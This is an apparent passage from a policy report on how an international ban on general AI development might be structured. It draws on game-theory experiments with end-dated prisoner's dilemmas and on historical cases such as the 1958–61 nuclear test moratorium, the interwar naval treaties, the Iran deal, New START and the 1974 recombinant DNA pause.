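| Chance that each government wants to lift the ban | Survival if both must agree to lift it | Survival if both must agree to extend it |
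|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.16 |

With renewal by default, the ban's chance of survival stays above the 0.5 threshold even when each government has a 60% chance of wanting it lifted, whereas with expiry by default it falls below the threshold when that chance is only 30%. The difference would be smaller in practice, because both governments would see much of the same evidence and so would tend to agree. If they always agreed, the default would make no difference, and the chance of survival in the last row would be 0.4.

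A ban that expires by default becomes harder to extend as membership grows. Finke's agreement would have 33 parties, the 32 NATO members and China. If all of them had to agree to an extension and each was 98% likely to, independently of the others, the chance of an extension would be about 51%. Finke suggests that, if unanimity seems too unlikely, the agreement could name a smaller group of signatories whose approval would be enough to move to the next phase. The same arrangement could cover extensions.

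Renewal by default has a drawback that Finke's sovereignty criterion captures. A government that wanted to resume development could be bound for as long as one rival objected, so it might refuse to sign, or sign and later leave. Renewal by default therefore protects a ban only if leaving is difficult. If either government would withdraw whenever it wanted the ban lifted, survival in the last row would drop from 0.64 to 0.16, the same as under expiry by default.

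Finke would allow withdrawal only after extraordinary events and with four months' notice. The event Finke has in mind is that a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data center. The fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements Finke cites. If no outside state had a realistic chance of building advanced AI, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out.

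Four months' notice suits an emergency in which an outsider is catching up, but it may be too short to protect members from each other. If the United States gave notice, China would have four months to restart from about seven months behind. A longer notice period would protect China better but leave all members more exposed to an outsider. The parties could allow four months' notice only when an outsider was catching up and require much longer notice otherwise, but they would then have to agree on whether one was catching up.

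## Laboratory experiments on games with a known end

Economists have tested the unraveling argument by paying people to play the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times. Usually each person plays a game of several rounds against one opponent, then starts a new game against someone else. In theory, both players should defect from the first round. In many of these experiments, experienced players instead cooperate for most of the game and defect shortly before the end.

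### Cooperation until the last few rounds

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Selten and Stoecker had 35 first-year economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 games of ten rounds each. In each round, players earned 60 pfennigs each if both cooperated and 10 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 145 and the other player lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices over an intercom and wrote down their reasons.

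The players had to learn to cooperate first. In the third game, only 4 of the 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then, after the first defection, had both players defect until the end. By the thirteenth game 16 pairs followed this pattern, and in the last game 17 did. (The experimenters used a fixed strategy in place of a missing player.) This is a problem for the explanation by Kreps and colleagues, in which doubt about the rival makes cooperation rational. Selten and Stoecker object that the theory predicts the pattern from the first game.

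Once the students had learned to cooperate, they began to defect earlier. The average round in which they planned to defect fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25, counting 11 for those who didn't plan to defect at all. At that speed, the average would have taken more than 40 further games to reach the first round. The groups differed a great deal, with one group's average falling from 7.8 to 5.5 and another's from 10.2 to 9.0. Three students never planned to defect, on principle.

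Selten and Stoecker explain the shift by how players react to the previous game. A player whose opponent defected first may plan to defect one round earlier next time. A player who defected first may plan to wait one round longer, since waiting might have earned more. If both defected in the same round, each may also plan to defect earlier, though this is usually less likely.

They then calculated what a very large population would do under these rules. In one case, nearly everyone ended up defecting in the last three rounds if a beaten player had a 26.4% chance of defecting earlier, and in the first three rounds if the chance was 26.5%. For small groups, the model implies that cooperation eventually disappears, though perhaps very slowly. The exact figures mean little for governments, but the result suggests that a small difference in how parties react to being beaten could determine whether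 a ban weakens only near its end or collapses entirely.

### Whether practice brings defection forward

James Andreoni and John Miller found the opposite trend in 1993. In their ten-round games, the first defection came on average in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) re-analyzed the data from this and four other experiments, with 340 subjects in all, to find out why the results conflicted.

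They conclude that, with practice, players learn both to use a threshold and to set it earlier. A player with a threshold cooperates until a chosen round as long as the opponent does, then defects for good. Beginners instead switch back and forth between cooperation and defection, so their first defection often comes early for no good reason. In the five experiments, the share of play that fitted a threshold rose from 52% in the first game to 79% in the last. The average first defection comes later with practice because the stray early defections disappear, even though the thresholds themselves move earlier.

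Embrey and colleagues also ran a new experiment with New York University undergraduates, who played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Players each earned 51 points for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector earned 87 points and the other player 5 in the harsh version, compared with 63 and 22 in the mild version.

The table's second column shows how confident a player must be that the opponent will cooperate until someone defects, rather than always defect, to expect a higher payoff from also cooperating until someone defects. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the figure would be 20% with four rounds and 6% with ten.

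| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperation in the last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, four rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Harsh, eight rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Mild, four rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Mild, eight rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

In the mild eight-round game, more players cooperated at the start of each game as they gained practice, yet hardly anyone cooperated in the last round. Among pairs that got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier with every ten games. This shift fits backward induction, but it happened very slowly.

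The games in the two middle rows require the same confidence, and Embrey and colleagues found no significant difference in first-round cooperation between them. They conclude that a longer game encourages cooperation mainly because players can gain more from cooperating, while a player who trusts a defector still loses only once. The difficulty of reasoning back through more rounds seems to matter little. The 12-percentage-point gap in the later games leaves some room for doubt, since they ran only three sessions of each version.

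If the same is true of governments, a 20-year ban should start with more cooperation than a two-year ban, even if every official understands backward induction.

To see where the trend would lead, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated 1,000 games. In the mild eight-round game, first-round cooperation stayed above 80%, but cooperation fell to 20% in the fourth round and 9% in the fifth. In the other three versions, first-round cooperation soon dropped below 10%. Most of the difference came from the payoffs. When the simulated players from the mild eight-round game faced the harsh payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games.

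In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2017), Andrew Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games online over 20 consecutive weekdays. The first defection came in earlier and earlier rounds until it settled after about a week. About 40% of the players were "resilient cooperators", who did not start defecting earlier even when holding out cost them money.

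The two studies differ on how much the most cooperative players matter. In the simulations by Embrey and colleagues, removing these players sped up the unraveling only a little. Mao and colleagues predict that a large enough minority of resilient cooperators can stop it permanently. Their study is the better evidence that unraveling can stop partway, because their subjects actually played hundreds of games.

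The existence of resilient cooperators is less reassuring for a ban between two governments, because either one can end the ban. If 40% of governments were resilient cooperators, both governments would be resilient cooperators in only 16% of randomly chosen pairs.

### Known ends and random ends

The previous section's argument for an uncertain end date predicts more cooperation when nobody knows which round is the last. Dal Bó tested this in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Half of the sessions used games of one, two or four rounds. In the other half, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, and Dal Bó set the odds so that the expected lengths matched those in the first half. Each student played up to ten games of each length and never met the same opponent twice.

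The table shows the share of students who cooperated in each round, from the fourth game onwards.

| Round | Exactly four rounds | Random end, four rounds expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 46% |
| 2 | 22% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 39% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% |

When students knew which round was the last, cooperation in that round fell to about the 10% seen in one-round games. These students also cooperated less in the first round than students whose games ended at random, even when both groups could expect the same number of rounds. In games expected to last two rounds, 13% cooperated in the first round with a known end and 31% with a random end.

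Dal Bó also tested the survival threshold, using two payoff tables for games with a 50% chance of continuing after each round. If players punish a defection by never cooperating again, cooperation can be sustained only if that chance is at least 54% with the first table and 45% with the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first table and 19% with the second. The threshold therefore mattered, but even when the chance of continuing was above it, pairs failed to cooperate in most rounds.

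*The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma experiment* (Normann and Wallace, 2012) compared games with a known end, an unknown end, and random ends with a high or low chance of continuing. Average cooperation did not differ significantly between them, although the rules may have affected how players behaved near the end. Players cooperated more in longer games, whether the length was certain or only expected.

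The most likely reason for the disagreement is practice. Normann and Wallace suggest that people may need to repeat the whole game before backward induction has much effect. Dal Bó's data fit this explanation. In the longest games, overall cooperation in the second and third games played was 28–29% with a random end and 30% with a known one. In the last three games played, it was 42–54% with a random end and 15–21% with a known one. According to *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, a 2018 survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette similarly concluded that random ends generally produce more cooperation and that the effect grows as people play more.

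This slightly weakens the case for an uncertain end date. Governments would go through a ban on general AI once, so the students' first few games may be the closer comparison, and in those games the uncertain end hardly helped. But governments have advisers who know the theory and would not need to discover the end effect by trial and error.

Random ends also tempt some players to defect. In an experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), people played against a computer that they knew would retaliate permanently. A substantial minority still defected in a round they guessed would be the last, and only 1–3% of subjects behaved exactly as the theory of rational choice predicts. Similarly, under a ban with regular reviews, a government that felt sure the next review would lift the ban might break it early, even if its confidence was misplaced.

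In another recent experiment, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their opponents to do (*Beliefs in Repeated Games*). The predictions were generally accurate, and players expected behavior to develop differently in games with a known end than in games with a random end. So players probably defect near a known end partly because they correctly expect their opponents to do so.

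### When to stop cooperating

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can return to cooperation after a defection. In the centipede game, a version of Rosenthal's example, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or go on, and the first to stop ends the game. This is closer to the case of a government that breaks out of a ban for good.

In *An experimental study of the centipede game* (1992), Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had pairs of students play for two piles of money, which started at 40 cents and 10 cents. On each turn, the player could take the larger pile and leave the smaller one to the opponent, which ended the game, or pass, which doubled both piles and gave the opponent the same choice. The game had four or six moves, and each student played ten times against different opponents.

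By backward induction, the first player should take the 40 cents at once. The first player did so in only 37 of 662 games. Both players passed every time in 23 games, and the other 602 ended somewhere in between.

Students stopped a little earlier in their later games. When McKelvey and Palfrey quadrupled the stakes, more games ended on the first move, though most still went further. They attribute the passing to a small share of altruists who always pass and play the same role as the tit-for-tat player in the model by Kreps and colleagues.

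Embrey and colleagues point out that the centipede game forces players to use a threshold strategy, because nobody can cooperate again after defecting. Players therefore don't need to learn such a strategy, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma learning it raises early cooperation. The centipede game may also resemble a ban in that the prize for stopping first grows with each pass, as the reward for a breakout would grow under a ban that lets chips accumulate.

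### Fast reactions

In most experiments, a player cannot respond to a defection until the next round. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea (2012) removed this delay in *A Continuous Dilemma* by letting two players switch between cooperation and defection at any moment during 60 seconds, while their payoffs built up continuously. Under most of the payoff settings, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%.

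When Friedman and Oprea divided the 60 seconds into eight turns, players cooperated less than half as much as in continuous play. Cooperation rose steadily as the turns got shorter, and came close to the continuous level with one-second turns. According to a re-analysis by Embrey and colleagues, the eight-turn games showed the usual end effect. By the last game, 63–87% of players cooperated in the first turn, depending on the payoffs, but under three of the four payoff tables only 3% cooperated in the last turn.

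Both versions have a known end, so backward induction predicts defection throughout. They differ in how much a player loses by mistiming defection. A player who can respond within a second loses at most about a second's payoff by waiting too long, but gives up ten seconds of mutual cooperation by defecting ten seconds too early. Players therefore have little reason to defect earlier.

Three years later, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues compared games with known and random ends in nearly continuous time. Contrary to Dal Bó, they found that players started and sustained cooperation more easily when they knew when the game would end. Players still defected near the end, but they did so later as they gained experience. A simple model in which players repeat what has worked before fits this behavior.

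The effect of a fixed end date on a ban may depend mainly on how long detection takes relative to the ban's length. If rivals take six months to notice a breach, a two-year ban has only four turns, like Dal Bó's longest game with a known end. A 20-year ban has 40 turns, which is closer to the continuous version. This comparison suggests that a fixed end date could be fairly harmless in a long ban with fast inspectors but a poor choice in a short ban with slow ones. The comparison does not hold if even a short lead is decisive.

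The number of parties also matters. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, ran continuous-time games without a fixed end for groups of different sizes. They kept the main payoffs the same, so the minimum patience needed for cooperation did not change with group size. Cooperation still fell as groups grew. This supports Scher and colleagues' preference for few members, although larger groups of states might have more ways to pressure a violator.

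### From students to governments

The stakes in these experiments were small. Dal Bó's students earned an average of about $19, and in one of his games a player facing a defector gained 12.5 cents by defecting too. McKelvey and Palfrey's results with larger stakes hint that players become less patient when more money is involved. But quadrupling a few dollars is little evidence of how a government would behave if it thought military dominance was at stake.

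A bigger difference is that the players in these experiments repeated the game many times. The students in Selten and Stoecker's experiment took about a dozen games to learn to cooperate, and another dozen to shift their defection earlier by less than two rounds. This gradual shift from game to game cannot happen within a single ban. Governments might reason that they should defect earlier, or learn it from previous treaties. They might also be as inconsistent as beginners, whose play fitted a threshold strategy less than half the time in the first of the longer games.

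The players also saw each other's move after every round, so nobody could pretend to cooperate while defecting in secret, the breach that most worries drafters of a ban. This makes a ban look more durable than it would be. The experiments also have the opposite bias, because the players could not sign an agreement, send inspectors or impose sanctions.

A betrayed player in the laboratory loses one round and can defect from then on, but a government that trusted a cheating rival might never recover. If the victim of a betrayal gets −99 instead of 0 in the ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the confidence a player needs that the other will cooperate rises from 6% to 86%. So the high cooperation at the start of long games may not carry over to a contest in which one side can gain a lasting lead.

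None of these games includes a danger that harms both players if one defects. A student who defects in the last round takes money from the opponent and risks nothing, which is why so few cooperate then. If governments believed that a race could kill everyone, their situation would be closer to a stag hunt, and they would not necessarily defect in the last month of a ban as most students do in the last round.

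## Arms-control agreements that had an end date

In the experiments, an early defection cost the other player a few cents. Governments have faced a similar choice over fleets and nuclear weapons, under agreements with known end dates. If the unraveling argument is right, each government should have broken its agreement early. Four cases are documented well enough to check this.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

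In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The moratorium rested on public promises by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, with no treaty or inspectors. A week into the talks, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, complained that Soviet tests were continuing. The tests soon stopped, and the United States kept to its offer.

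The one-year suspension of nuclear tests was due to end on 31 October 1959, but the talks had stalled until Eisenhower could meet the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The United States and Britain therefore extended their promises not to test to 31 December. According to Time, the Soviet Union announced the next day that it would not test until somebody else did. The United States then had to either take the blame for resuming first or leave the suspension in place. Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, wanted to resume testing. He argued, Time reported, that the country must not fall behind and could test underground.

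On 29 December Eisenhower let the promise lapse in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*. The United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would announce any resumption in advance, and its laboratories would continue weapons research in the meantime. The next day the Atomic Energy Commission (1959), which ran the weapons program, drafted a reply to questions about how ready it was to test again.

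None of the three governments tested for 20 months after the date passed, longer than the 14 months when the American promise had an end date. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The blame for testing first seems to have deterred the three governments, like the penalty in the 24-month illustration, and it probably outweighed what they would have gained from a few months of tests.

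The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961. Newspapers from the next day, held in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, reported that it planned bombs of up to 100 megatons, about 5,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A nuclear chronology from the human-rights organisation ICAAD lists shots on 23 and 30 October with estimated yields of 30 and 50 megatons. Soviet scientists carried out more than 50 tests by early November, too many to have organised in a few days. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume. The preparations therefore took at least seven weeks, while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva.

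The United States had prepared much less. In July and August 1961, staff at an American weapons laboratory discussed the cables they would need, but laboratory notes held by ICAAD suggest that nobody told them to go ahead. A government study, also in the ICAAD records and apparently from the same summer, listed what the country could gain from testing. It recommended that the president, if he decided to resume, first announce publicly that he had ordered preparations. This would have given the warning that Eisenhower had promised.

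Kennedy did not resume testing immediately. He and the British prime minister proposed a ban on tests that produce fallout, and he left the offer open until 9 September, but on 5 September he ordered underground tests. The first took place in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Kennedy said the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", according to Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. The United States did not conduct large tests in the atmosphere until the Dominic series in the Pacific, which began in April 1962.

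The Soviet head start in nuclear testing was two weeks for small tests and nearly eight months for large ones. It doesn't seem to have changed the military balance, because the United States had several times as many warheads. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones.

The end date does not explain the break well, because it had passed 20 months earlier. In an estimate of 7 September 1961, American intelligence agencies gave technical reasons (U.S. State Department, *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*, 1961). They thought the most urgent motive was work on missile defences, and that Soviet scientists also wanted to test very large bombs and more efficient designs. Khrushchev said his military leaders were pressing for tests. This pressure grows during a moratorium that lets laboratories keep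 working, because untested designs accumulate. The anniversary commentary in Project Syndicate (2011) similarly describes the moratorium as fragile from the start, with weapons establishments pushing hard to resume testing. The Berlin crisis, during which the wall went up on 13 August, probably made Moscow care less about being blamed.

According to the fuller text of the same estimate, the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), Soviet leaders probably believed in the spring of 1961 that the United States would soon resume testing and take the blame for it. By July or August it appeared that Washington had not decided to resume. If the agencies were right, Moscow waited because it expected its rival to defect soon, whereas in the unraveling argument that expectation makes each party hurry to defect first.

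### The naval treaties, 1922–36

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and agreed on a ratio between their fleets, which allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States had. They also stopped building new battleships, with a few exceptions, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended this halt to the end of 1936.

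The Washington treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless one of the parties had given two years' notice. Notice from one party ended it for all five. The notice period was much longer than the four months that Finke suggests for an AI treaty.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, almost as late as it could. It said it objected to the ratio, which it called "so detrimental to our national prestige" in a statement on Papers Past. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and acted alone when they refused. In its note, which the U.S. State Department published, Japan denied any intention of building up its navy. Replying for the United States, Hull (1934) expressed regret in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. The Times of London called the notice "universally foreseen",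 according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*.

Governments prepared legally for the end of the treaties, which limited ships but not design work. In the autumn of 1934, before their government gave notice, Japanese designers started on the Yamato class, which had 18-inch guns and displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the limit. Britain designed the King George V class within the limit and ordered its guns in 1936. The U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* contains correspondence from the same year among the United States, Britain and Japan about keeping extra ships under two articles of the 1930 treaty.

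One party, France, built too early. In October 1935, 14 months before the treaties expired, it laid down the battleship Richelieu, which took it over its allowance of 70,000 tons of new battleships. It did so mainly because Italy had started two large battleships and Germany was rearming. Some navies also secretly built cruisers above the weight limit, but they had been doing this since the 1920s, when the treaties were still far from expiring.

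Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it legally could after the treaty expired. The United States followed in October. Japan had ended the treaty and most wanted to be free of its limits, but it did not lay down the Yamato until 4 November, ten months after Britain started.

Britain's early start left its new battleships with smaller guns than the American ones. At the London Naval Conference of December 1935 to March 1936 (U.S. State Department, *London Naval Conference, 1935*), Britain, the United States and France agreed to limit battleship guns to 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan, which had left the conference, did not accept. Britain had already committed itself to 14-inch guns in order to start on time, but the Americans had not yet begun and switched to 16-inch guns. King George V entered service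 in December 1940, four months before the American North Carolina and a year before Japan's Yamato. Aircraft later sank Yamato and one of the two battleships Britain had laid down on the first day.

Unequal gains and a change of government explain Japan's decision better than the end date does. Japanese officers had resented the ratio since 1922. By 1934 opponents of the treaties dominated the navy, and Japan had seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations. Its government would probably have left the treaties even without an end date. The date determined when Japan left, and it may have delayed Japan's naval buildup, because Japan could leave legally at the end of 1936 and had less reason to break the treaty openly before then.

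### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The six countries measured the deal's value in breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon. The deal lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year (Arms Control Association, 2021). Its terms limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 centrifuges, all of the oldest type, for ten years.

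The limits lapsed in steps, and everyone could calculate what would happen to the breakout time as they did.

| Year of the deal | What changed or was due to change | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits begin | About 12 months |
| 8 | Iran may make and stockpile advanced centrifuges | |
| 10 | Iran may enrich with advanced centrifuges | |
| 13 | Planned growth under way | 4 months |
| 16 | Main limits on centrifuges gone | 3 weeks |

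The steps and the three-week figure come from the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank. The four-month figure is from the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), which first estimated six months but revised this after seeing Iran's unpublished enrichment plan. Obama told NPR (2015) that the breakout time would shrink "almost down to zero" by years 13 to 15, but defended the deal because it would keep that time at a year or more for at least 13 years. So in this case, the agreement's own terms shortened Gan's response window.

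Critics argued that Iran could become nearly able to build a nuclear weapon without violating the deal. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* traced how, provision by provision. This concern differs from the fear of early defection, because a government that may install better centrifuges in year 10 has little reason to risk sanctions by installing them in year 7. The lapsing limits encouraged Iran to comply and wait, but they also gave its opponents a reason to leave the deal while Iran's breakout time was still long.

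The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, more than five years before the first important limit on centrifuges was due to lapse. President Trump cited the expiring limits among his reasons. Of the four cases, this is the clearest in which a known end date helped bring down an agreement early. But Obama had agreed to the deal knowing the same dates, and Trump had campaigned against it in 2016 on several grounds, including Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. Without the change of president, the United States would very likely have stayed in. It left because it wanted to restore sanctions, not to get a head start.

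Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages from July 2019. By December 2020 its breakout time was three to four months. Going back to the deal would not have restored the original breakout time. JINSA (2022), an advocacy group critical of the deal, calculated that by February 2022 Iran was running 1,856 advanced centrifuges, which could do as much work as about 7,970 of the old ones. Even if Iran stored them all under a restored deal, it could reinstall them, so its breakout time would be about 6.5 months.

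The other parties to the Iran nuclear deal had until 18 October 2025 to restore United Nations sanctions without any of them being able to veto the decision. Britain, France and Germany had had grounds to do this for years, but they started the 30-day procedure only on 28 August 2025. The sanctions returned at the end of September, three weeks before the deadline, though Iran, Russia and China disputed that this was valid. The deadline seems to have hurried the three countries, because they would have lost this power by waiting. An AI treaty whose sanctions lapsed together with the ban would create the same incentive to act before the end date.

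By then the dispute had turned into a war. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Another war began about three weeks after New START expired in February 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* (2026). Iran's shorter breakout time did not get it a weapon and may have helped to provoke an attack. Iran's know-how is harder to remove. A blog post, Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, estimates that even if a new deal eliminated every centrifuge and all enriched uranium, Iran's breakout time would be only six or seven months, assuming it had centrifuges ready to install.

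### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The parties could extend it once, by up to five years, and did so in 2021. After that, it had to end on 5 February 2026 unless they negotiated something new.

Both sides kept the means to expand quickly. Each has about 4,000 warheads, some 1,700 of them deployed, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The United States also complied partly in ways it could undo. It put one warhead on each of its 400 Minuteman III missiles, which can carry more, and converted 30 of its 76 B-52H bombers to conventional weapons only. It also closed four of the 24 missile tubes on each Ohio-class submarine. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*, an Italian report on American options after the treaty,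 describes these changes.

Verification under New START broke down years before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, though both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits. In the last data they exchanged, from September 2022, the United States had 659 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 540 (Lewis 2026, *The 700 Club*). Neither country openly broke the limits after inspections stopped.

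In September 2025 President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally observe New START's limits for one more year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. Officials reportedly discussed a six-month understanding on the day the treaty expired. Six days later the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. By August, Washington was still declining to talk, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

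No arms race has been visible so far, as most experts interviewed for NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) expected in the short run. American preparations are harder to judge. The Air Force said it was ready to add warheads to its missiles if ordered. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within a week of the expiry that the Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. But in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, the naval officer Howard (2026) still counted 20 working tubes on each submarine in October.

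Russia's promise depends on this difference. Reopening four tubes on each of the 14 submarines would add 56 missiles, raising the 2022 total of 659 launchers to 715, just over the old limit, though some submarines are always out of service for repairs. Without inspections or data exchanges, Moscow would have to rely on satellites and spies to decide whether the United States had exceeded the limit.

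American experts disagree about whether the United States should expand its strategic nuclear arsenal after New START. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026) recommends about 2,400 deployed warheads, 55% more than the treaty allowed. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team for New START, warned the Senate that if the United States started adding warheads, Russia could sprint ahead. The Pentagon is revising its strategy to rely more on short-range nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), this could weaken the case for a larger strategic force, while making a limited nuclear war easier to contemplate.

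The treaty probably ended without a successor mainly because of China, which never joined it. China's arsenal has grown to about 600 warheads and could pass 1,000 by 2030, and Washington did not want to keep limits that bound only the United States and Russia. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the three countries met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

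Lewis proposes that each of the three promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the others do. He estimates that China would have about 642 if it loaded every launcher, so nobody would have to dismantle anything. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that China might accept this. Such a promise would have no end date and would be as easy to abandon as the Soviet promise of 1959 not to test until another country did.

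The United States and Russia previously went 14 months without a treaty, from the expiry of START in December 2009 until New START took effect in February 2011. Lewis notes that Moscow refused Washington's proposal for a short political pledge not to build beyond the old limits. Neither side raced to build more weapons during the gap, but unlike in 2026, they were close to agreeing on a replacement.

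### No cascade, but plenty of preparation

| Agreement | End date | First open break | Response of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | 31 December 1959 | Soviet tests, 20 months after it | American tests two weeks later |
| Naval treaties | 31 December 1936 | French battleship, 14 months before it | The main naval powers waited until 1937 |
| Iran deal | In steps, mostly from 2023 | American exit, five years before the first main step | Iran exceeded its limits a year later |
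| New START | 5 February 2026 | Russia suspended inspections and data, three years before it | Both said they kept to the numbers |

None of the four cases shows a cascade of earlier and earlier defections. One could well have started under the naval treaties, because France broke its limit with 14 months to go and everyone knew that Japan was leaving, but Britain and the United States still waited for the legal date. The cases do show countries preparing within the rules. That preparation led to a rush on the first day in 1937 and a large series of tests in 1961, but so far it has led to neither after New START.

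Changes of government and political crises mostly explain when these agreements broke down. A ten-year ban on AI would span at least two American presidential elections, and the United States left the Iran deal after one. The agreements also benefited some parties more than others. Japan disliked its naval ratio from the beginning, and American opponents of the Iran deal thought its later years favoured Iran. A known end date makes such grievances worse, because a party that expects to be worse off at the end has a reason to leave early.

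These cases probably make early collapse look rarer than it is. Governments would not have signed an agreement they expected to collapse, so such agreements are missing from the record. A head start was also worth little in all four cases, which gave governments less reason to leave before the end date. Britain gained a few months with its battleships, and extra warheads add little to an arsenal that can already destroy the other side.

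The test moratorium most resembles a ban on general AI, because it stopped a step in developing weapons without limiting the number of weapons. It also produced the worst surprise, because Soviet scientists prepared a series of tests while their diplomats were still negotiating, and American officials learned of it only when Moscow announced it. The United States could respond within two weeks because its laboratories had never stopped working. A country that had complied with a ban on AI research would be slower to restart, especially if its researchers had moved on to other work.

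## Pauses and moratoria in science, whaling and AI companies

The nuclear and naval agreements had end dates, but biologists, whaling nations and AI companies have tried halts that would end after a review or once safeguards existed. If the earlier argument about conditions is right, these halts should run into trouble when the parties can see that the condition is about to be met.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

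In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to give a common gut bacterium genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and carry the genes into people, so he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking everyone else to hold back too. It covered experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they don't have in nature, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories wanted researchers to wait until they understood the hazards better or knew how to keep the new molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly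 when the halt would be reviewed.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to replace the halt with graded containment, which matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The safest experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while the most dangerous permitted ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed rules in June 1976.

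Nobody is known to have broken the halt before Asilomar. It lasted only seven months, and a biologist had little to gain from a secret experiment, because recognition comes from publishing. A government or an AI company loses much less by keeping its work secret, since it can use a better model without telling anyone.

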